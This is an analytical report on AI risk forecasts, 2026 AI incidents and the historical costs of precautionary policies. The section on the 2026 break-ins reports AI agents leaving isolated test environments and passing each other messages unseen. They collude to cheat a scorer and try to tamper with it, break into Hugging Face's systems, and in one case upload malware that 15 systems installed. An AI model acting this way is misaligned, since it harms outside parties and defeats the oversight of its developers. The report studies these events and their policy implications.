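Most of these measures rest on undated warnings, which nobody can score for accuracy. Some people have given a timeframe, and several of the most alarming predictions date from autumn 2026. Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying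 that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, warned in November of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war.

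The table adds older predictions and two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a small research group: the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) and the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI will have ended the world | January 2030 | Open |
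| Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Criminals could use cloned voices and automated phishing | 2023 | Borne out in kind |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might use GPT-2 for fake news and spam | None | Fell short |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Models trained on text will never learn that objects move with the table under them | Never | Failed within about a year |
| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get As on five of six of his economics exams | January 2029 | Failed; GPT-4 got its first A in March 2023 |
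| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | AI may enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | July 2026 | Ability partly borne out; no known attack |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information will be the worst global risk and could disrupt elections | January 2026 | Fell short on elections |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
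| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2030 | Open |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI could be out of control | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | Agents may be able to take over the internet | September 2027 | Open |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone | 2036 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers better than any human team will probably arrive | End of 2027 | Open |
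| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI could take over | November 2027 | Open |
| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | About 20 per cent chance that AI ends normal life | November 2027 | Open |

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, so their record doesn't show how often such predictions come true. Many are also only claims that something could happen, which are hard to prove wrong.

Of the alarms that fell short, the one about elections was the most widely shared. The World Economic Forum based its ranking on a survey of about 1,500 experts, at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote. Some people did try to deceive voters. In January 2024 a robocall in a copy of Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Biden still won it. The Alan Turing Institute in London looked for evidence that AI content had changed the results of the British,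 European and American elections and found none. Narayanan and Kapoor studied 78 uses of AI in elections that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive.

Synthetic video could have had a small effect on a close race without anyone noticing. But protective measures are a poor explanation for the lack of a large effect, because Indian parties used synthetic video freely in 2024 and nobody has shown that it decided that election either.

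Brundage and colleagues' less dramatic forecast about crime was more accurate. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like the parent company's chief executive. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

Amodei's warning about biological attacks is harder to assess. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. This supports his claim about what AI can do, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack.

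Sceptics, like most forecasters, have been wrong mainly about the pace of progress. Caplan, an economist, expected his exams to be too hard for AI for six years, but they were too hard for only about two months. He also took the other side of Yudkowsky's bet. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet was worthwhile for Yudkowsky only if Caplan paid in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

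In this small set, forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to come true early, while forecasts of mass harm have come true late or not at all. This is some reason to treat the two kinds of forecast separately, even when the same person makes both.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI learns to do AI research. In one ending, people slow down and keep control. In the other, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it.

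AI 2027 is an illustrative scenario, but it contains many checkable details. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Readers who remember only the title could easily think the prediction was firmer than it was.

The first results came in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July as more data came in. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged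 most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI assistants would be impressive but unreliable.

Forecasters rarely publish such a score with a spreadsheet that others can check. However, these forecasters graded their own predictions, and the score depends on how they combined the grades. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent in February. None of the graded predictions concerned AI escaping human control, which happens later in the scenario.

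The AI Futures Project's estimates have moved in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029. In April he moved it up to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

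The large change came on 10 November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that their scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group.

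They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, and they call for a pause.

They deserve credit for changing their minds on new evidence, as Tetlock's more accurate forecasters did. But a model whose predictions were this far off within three months cannot be very precise. The new date also depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and near the bottom of that range the new evidence would be much less surprising. The methods in the update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried about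 AI, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts from one week.

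The agents worked in separate, supposedly isolated environments. One found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 used it. Within hours they worked out how to cheat on the whole test. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating showed, so they spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

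ABC News reported that the recent hacks showed AI agents "can conspire to deceive humans". But investigators found that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mainly trying to deceive a program. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' use of similar message boards since May.

Versions of Anthropic's model Claude also broke into outside systems during security tests, in four incidents that the company assessed in a report published in September. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran the episode with stronger hints that the target was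 real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The other cases were more mixed. One model stopped its attack once it recognised that the systems were real, though reruns suggested this was luck. Muncaster describes how an early version of another model tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a faulty set-up kept the test running and the model broke into an outside machine. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It also withdrew its July statement that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. These are Anthropic's conclusions about its own models, and it has given METR access to the evidence for a separate investigation.

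The incidents confirm a warning from 2016, when Amodei and several colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score by cheating on the measure instead of doing the task. OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale and harmed an outside company in the process. The incidents also count against Andreessen's 2023 argument that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, because software can pursue an objective through somebody else's computers without being alive.

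The evidence for extinction is much thinner. The usual argument has four steps: AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, they seek resources and access because these help with almost any goal, they become able to defeat human resistance, and nobody stops them in time. The agents of 2026 took the first two steps in a limited way, for example by gathering passwords. People did not always stop them in time. Anthropic found its incidents only later, by searching its records, and one run ended only when the model had used up its token budget. But investigators reported motives related to the tests, not to lasting control, and small failures like these do not show how likely a large one is.

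The incidents should change someone's mind more if they would be surprising in a world where the danger is small. Suppose a person gives AI takeover a 5 per cent chance and thinks that incidents like these would be 90 per cent likely in a world heading for it. If the incidents would be 50 per cent likely even without a coming takeover, because companies are careless with new software, the person's estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. If they would be only 10 per cent likely without one, it should rise to 32 per cent. A sceptic who always expected sloppy testing can therefore reasonably give the incidents little weight, unlike one who used to say that AI would never do such things.

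### From "hoax" to task force

The break-ins gave the industry's warnings new force in Washington. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for slower development and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Altman agreed, and said international coordination would need the government's help. Two days later Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

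Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Opinions about AI risk thus became a sign of party loyalty, although some of the loudest warnings came from the heads of companies. A warning against the speaker's own interest is normally a reason to listen, but Trump treated these warnings as suspicious, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

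Trump's position was less absolute than his posts suggested. In the same week he said "we have to be a little careful". By the end of the month he had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that on 4 October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

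The task force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, so creating it did not amount to admitting that the warnings were right. It has no new legal powers over companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development, but the R Street Institute thought it was unlikely to move. In the weeks after the break-ins, catastrophe arguments were on the president's agenda but had not led to a binding federal rule.

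### The sceptics and the safety researchers

In the R Street Institute article, Marc Hyden groups fears about AI with earlier prophecies of doom, such as the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012 and a post by the climate activist Greta Thunberg that "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". But Thunberg's post relayed a scientist's reported view that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, so 2023 was the deadline for acting, not the predicted date of the disaster.

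CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis, makes the same case with a similar flaw. Lewis calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. He contrasts this with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some later estimates exceed 20 million, so the warning was roughly right.

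Hyden proposes that companies regulate themselves, since they employ safety experts and already detect attempts at misuse. The break-ins are a problem for this view because they happened inside the companies with the most such experts. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and its first search of its records missed one of the four incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. Companies could do that voluntarily, but someone outside would need to know whether they had done it.

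In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, the political writer Michael Lind (2026) doubts that self-regulation would work where the possible harm is serious, but he also rejects a comprehensive AI law. He writes that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence, which existing laws can govern with some changes. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under Biden, both favour relying mainly on current law.

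This works well for a faulty medical device or a fraudulent advertisement, but less well for the break-ins, which involved general-purpose models in internal tests, outside any of the industries Lind lists. The main American law against hacking also depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody is known to have intended these attacks. Victims can still sue for negligence, which may make companies more careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but lawsuits would be no use after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

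Many safety researchers read the same events as a sign that time is short. They stress that developers could not reliably control or monitor systems that were still fairly limited, while those systems were speeding up the creation of stronger ones. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose control during 2027, though he considers it unlikely, and that plans should also allow for slower progress. He adds that past predictive failures "are not what is important". Those failures do matter for deciding whom to believe, but many recent ones in this field came from expecting too little progress.

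The coming year will test some of these forecasts better than others. If one person gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster within a year and another gives 1 per cent, the first expects an uneventful year with 80 per cent probability and the second with 99 per cent. After such a year, someone who had trusted both equally should still give the more worried person a 45 per cent chance of being right. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is easier to check, because its authors think it more likely than not by the end of 2027 and have defined what would count as one.

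## What have policies made in fear of catastrophe cost?

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to measure their costs. Economists have had time to estimate the costs of older precautions, sometimes in deaths. Each estimate compares what happened with what might have happened if the government had chosen differently, and most disputes are about that alternative.

### Germany's reactors

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Germany got roughly a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. Within months the government closed eight of its 17 reactors for good, and the last three shut in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the policy cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the higher risk of death from air pollution.

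*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes how the researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output, given demand, fuel prices and the output of renewables. They ran the model once with the nuclear closures and once as if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

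Many people quote a higher figure from an earlier version. In January 2020, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha circulated a working paper under the same title, with data only to 2017. It estimated that the phaseout cost $12 billion a year and caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. The Washington Examiner used the death toll in its headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The top of the published cost range is only about $9 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

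The working paper's own estimates are a reason for caution, because one is about twice the other. The main estimate, $8.7 billion a year for air pollution alone, was calculated by multiplying each plant's extra emissions by published figures for the harm they do to health, with each death valued at $7.9 million. A second calculation, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths. Jarvis and colleagues preferred the higher figure because the second method covered fewer pollutants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

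Estimates for the whole phase-out differ even more. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000.

The closures also removed some risk of an accident. Estimates of what Fukushima will cost Japan run from $330 billion to $750 billion. The world's reactors have had two accidents that serious, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed by 2017 would have had one such accident in about 1,000 years. Even if an accident cost $750 billion, avoiding that risk was worth about $0.75 billion a year, well below the lowest estimate of what the policy cost. People who especially dread a disaster that empties whole towns might reasonably pay more than that,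 but they would have to pay at least four times as much to justify the policy.

It is less clear how much of this cost came from the fear that followed Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already agreed to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010, then reversed that decision after the accident in 2011. The pollution deaths also came from burning coal, and Germany could have closed coal plants before reactors.

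### Winter deaths in Japan

Japan had stronger reasons to stop its reactors, because a tsunami had just exposed how weak its safety regulation was. All of them had shut down by May 2012, and apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity as it became more expensive, and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

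In a summary for the Cato Institute, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these deaths with 1,232 from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that stopping nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident. But the evacuation was also a precaution. Many of those who died were old or ill people whom the authorities moved in a hurry, and some would probably have lived if they had stayed. If we count the evacuation deaths as harm from precaution, the precautions look even worse next to the radiation, although nobody knows how many cancers the evacuation prevented.

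The price effect is hard to isolate because the government urged everyone to save power after the earthquake, so some people would have used less heating at any price. The estimate leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel, which would raise the total. It also covers the whole shutdown, though few people would have wanted every reactor to keep running without an inspection. Only the harm from the later part of the shutdown, after a reasonable time for checks, is clearly due to excessive caution.

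### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children worldwide each year, and about half die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors had a prototype in 1999. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of ten years of delay.

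The estimate uses the pessimistic scenario for the rice's benefits from an earlier study, which attributed about 71,600 child deaths a year in India to the deficiency. Introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy years over the long run, compared with 4.14 million if it were introduced in 2012, and the difference is the 1.4 million lost to the delay. These totals discount later years by 3 per cent a year. Without that discount, the loss is about 2 million, or 204,000 for each year of delay, which is roughly 9 per cent of the yearly harm the deficiency does in India.

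Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how large a cost the Indian government must have seen in approving the rice, given that it had not done so. In their model, a government waits if the perceived cost is greater than *G*:

*G* = *N* × [*μ* + (1 − *q*) × *h*] / (*μ* + *h*)

*N* is the net value of the rice to India, $2.76 billion. The discount rate *μ* is about 3 per cent, and *h* is the rate at which the government's doubts are settled, here 10 per cent a year. *q* is the probability that the doubts prove baseless, which the paper sets at one half. The result is $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year for a decade. Wesseler and Zilberman call this the economic power of the opposition. But the model assumes that the government's doubts were the only thing delaying planting, so it would give the same result even if breeders had not finished developing the rice.

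Breeders had not finished Golden Rice by 2002. The rice then contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and later versions contained up to 35. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the claim that it was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). In 2017 the International Rice Research Institute, which led the work in the Philippines, still listed developing suitable Asian varieties among the remaining tasks. Protesters wrecked a test plot there in 2013, but Stone said in the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) that the rice had done badly in other plots and that nobody had yet applied for approval. Stone and Glover argue in *Disembedding grain* that the main obstacle is the difficulty of breeding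 the trait into varieties that grow well locally.

*Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) reports the same trouble in India, after researchers bred the trait into Swarna, a very widely grown Indian rice. The plants made plenty of beta-carotene but were stunted and pale, and their yield was drastically lower. The inserted DNA had landed inside one of the rice's own genes and disrupted it.

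In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply that regulation caused much of this slowness. Regulators approve a single "event", which is one insertion of the new genes at one place in the plant's DNA. Breeders therefore choose one event and cross it into local varieties instead of trying many insertions in many varieties at once. The Swarna failure fits this reply fairly well, since an insertion elsewhere might not have damaged the same gene. By 2021, Biswas, Swamy and colleagues had reported breeding another event into a variety that covers about a quarter of Bangladesh's irrigated rice land in the dry season (*Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice*).

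Regulation probably delayed Golden Rice, but by less than the ten years assumed in the calculation. For each year of delay that was due to ordinary plant breeding, the undiscounted total should be about 200,000 healthy years lower. The later delays are easier to blame on opposition. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers and campaigners, including Greenpeace, petitioned against it.

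### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 others at the base had caught it. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people between October and mid-December, when the government suspended the programme.

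Doctors had noticed that some recently vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all. Most patients recover, but around one in twenty died, which implies 20 to 30 deaths. The epidemic never came, and the virus does not seem to have spread beyond Fort Dix. Hansen and Tickner count the programme among their four regulatory false positives and add that it diverted resources from other serious health risks.

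The decision to prepare was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent. The 1918 flu killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 2 per cent chance of a repeat meant an average of 13,500 deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as one decision. Officials could have stored the doses and waited to see whether anyone outside Fort Dix fell ill. Waiting was risky because flu can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people, but by October the virus had not appeared for eight months.

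### Sterilisation in India

Fear of overpopulation led to the gravest harm, because governments deliberately used force on people's bodies. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Over the next two financial years, doctors sterilised about 11 million people, more than 8 million of them in the year to March 1977, which was three times as many as in the year before.

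State governments gave sterilisation quotas to officials, police and teachers, and withheld the pay of those who fell short. Some authorities refused licences, housing or loans to parents who would not have the operation. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry after the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Other people came forward willingly or for the money, and nobody knows what share of the 11 million people sterilised had a real choice.

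India's efforts to limit births began before Ehrlich's predictions of famine. The country launched a national family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before *The Population Bomb*, and officials were setting targets and paying people to accept sterilisation well before the book came out. In 1967 an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for men with three or more children. Ehrlich took up the proposal in his book, writing that the United States should have pressed India to carry it out and calling this "coercion in a good cause".

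Broader Western alarm had more influence. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly describes how American foundations and foreign advisers helped build the system of targets and payments that India's government later took to extremes during the Emergency. Between 1965 and 1967, President Johnson released food aid to India a little at a time, partly to press the government on farming and birth control. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976, near the height of the campaign, and praised the government's political will.

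But Indian planners had worried about population since before independence, and a decade of foreign pressure had produced nothing on this scale. In 1975 the government became able to ignore courts, newspapers and voters, and the prime minister's son Sanjay made sterilisation a personal cause. Gandhi called an election in March 1977 and lost it badly. Sterilisations fell below a million in the following year, although India's population was growing about as fast as before and Western experts were still worried. Fear of population growth provided a justification for the campaign and much of the system for carrying it out, but the suspension of democracy made mass coercion possible.

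### One child in China

Western ideas contributed more directly to China's one-child policy, according to the American anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh. Her book *Just One Child* (2008) follows Song Jian, a missile guidance engineer. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song learned of European work that analysed population using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Some of that work shared its intellectual origins with *The Limits to Growth*.

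Back in Beijing, Song and his colleagues modeled China's population somewhat like a missile's path, with the birth rate as the control. They projected that if women kept having three children each, as in 1975, the country would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. They also calculated an ideal population of 650 to 700 million, based on rough assumptions about food, water and economic growth. China already had nearly a billion people, so the quickest way to reach the target was to limit almost every couple to one child, starting at once. Few social scientists could challenge the computer work, because Mao's government had shut down most of their field for two decades. In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

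The model had a large error that its users could have seen. A projection that held the fertility rate at three children per woman for a century was already out of date, because the average in China had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade, under an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Party school, argued in 1979 for allowing two children if couples married late and waited between births. From 1985 the government let him test this in Yicheng, a rural county, and the population there grew no faster than in comparable places under stricter rules.

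China's population policy led to violence. In 1983 officials ordered the sterilisation of one partner in couples who already had two children, and Chinese statistics for that year record about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. That year the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of the campaign, and Indira Gandhi.

Other scholars think Greenhalgh overstates Song's influence. The sociologists Martin Whyte and Wang Feng and the demographer Yong Cai argued in 2015 that coercion was already common in the 1970s campaign, and that leaders had begun to push for one child before they saw Song's projections. Deng Xiaoping wanted a large rise in income per person by 2000, and fewer births were an easy way to raise the average. On this view, the model gave scientific authority to a choice leaders were already making. Even so,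 it probably helped make the rule stricter and more general by ruling out the two-child alternative. *The Limits to Growth* did not recommend forced abortion or a national quota.

### Lead and asbestos

Governments have also done great harm by ignoring warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies". American companies began selling it in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The next year, several workers who made the compound went mad and died, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no reason for a ban but called for more research, and the industry then funded most of it. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell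 it, stopped in 2021.

In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 each. They combined surveys of lead in children's blood with records of leaded petrol use to estimate each generation's exposure, then applied earlier findings on how far lead lowers IQ. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, but lead levels in blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as leaded petrol use declined.

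Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield calculated in 2011 that getting rid of leaded petrol prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide. They extrapolated from results in the United States to countries with very different traffic and health, so the global estimate is much less certain than the American one.

Asbestos has the better estimate of the harm caused by delay. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive still attributes about 5,000 deaths a year to past exposure, because the cancers take decades to appear. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. These totals include people whom no early ban could have saved. The first volume of *Late Lessons*, from 2001, cites a Dutch study that tried to count only the avoidable deaths. It estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link to a cancer of the lining of the lung was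 plausible but unproven, would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 deaths expected in the Netherlands by 2030. The country banned asbestos in 1993, and the delay also added about €19 billion in compensation and building costs.

### Why the totals cannot be added up

Comparing deaths across these cases does not show whether excessive caution is a safer mistake than neglect. By the figures here, lead and asbestos killed far more people than the German and Japanese nuclear shutdowns, but the cases are not a random sample. Lead and asbestos are among the worst missed warnings of the twentieth century, and economists study nuclear closures partly because power companies keep excellent records. A drug or crop that a company abandoned because approval seemed unlikely leaves almost nothing to measure.

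Even complete columns would leave out the cases where governments acted on a warning and prevented a disaster, as with the ozone layer, and those where they ignored a false alarm and lost nothing. A more cautious government would have more of the first kind and fewer of the second, so its mistakes alone cannot show whether it chose well. Hansen and Tickner add that even one mistaken rule needs a full assessment, including the costs and benefits of whatever people used instead. The German estimate does this for coal. Anyone making a similar estimate for leaded petrol would have to ask why refiners did not use alcohol, which engineers already knew would stop the knocking.

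When a harm has two necessary causes, separate tallies of the harm due to each will count it twice. Suppose India's mass sterilisations required both a long-standing fear of overpopulation and a government unchecked by courts or elections. Removing either would have prevented most of them, so a historian of population alarm and a historian of dictatorship could each truthfully attribute nearly all of the worst year's 8 million sterilisations to the cause they study. The same applies to the Japanese winter deaths, which required both a shutdown and a lack of help for people who could not afford heating.

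Converting all harms into money makes it possible to add them up, but it hides a choice about whose lives are worth more. The German working paper valued a death at $7.9 million, while the Golden Rice study valued a year of healthy life in India at $500, a deliberately low figure. Those values make one German death equivalent to 15,800 years of healthy Indian life. Ten years of extra German air pollution would cost $87 billion on the working paper's figures, while ten years without Golden Rice would cost India about $0.7 billion. If each of the 11,000 German victims lost ten years of life, Germany would lose 110,000 years, compared with 1.4 million for India by Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation. The Indian delay would then have done about thirteen times more harm than the German policy in years of life, even though the German policy did over a hundred times more harm in money.

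## What do catastrophe narratives do to public debate?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that catastrophe narratives do harm even when they lead to no law, because they draw attention away from problems people already have. Other critics say that false alarms teach people to ignore true ones, or that frightening forecasts let experts decide questions that belong to voters. An estimate of deaths or financial costs would not include these harms, but researchers have tested parts of these claims.

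### The distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reduces the complaint about talk of extinction to two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer the conversation towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

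They found little support for the four effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that, and it probably explains the growth in fear too. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Politicians kept working on present harms, as in Biden's executive order and California's laws on deepfakes.

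Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. Suppose a legislature that held ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, now holds forty and gives half of them to extinction. The share of hearings about present harms has halved, but their number has doubled to twenty. Whether talk of extinction has distracted from present harms depends on how many hearings there would have been without it. If ChatGPT alone would have led to thirty, all about present harms, then present harms are getting ten fewer hearings than they would have.

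The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, which concentrated on the most advanced models. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming more than air pollution. That explains the choice of subject but does not show that it drew no attention away from other harms, and they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has an interest in the answer. The House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

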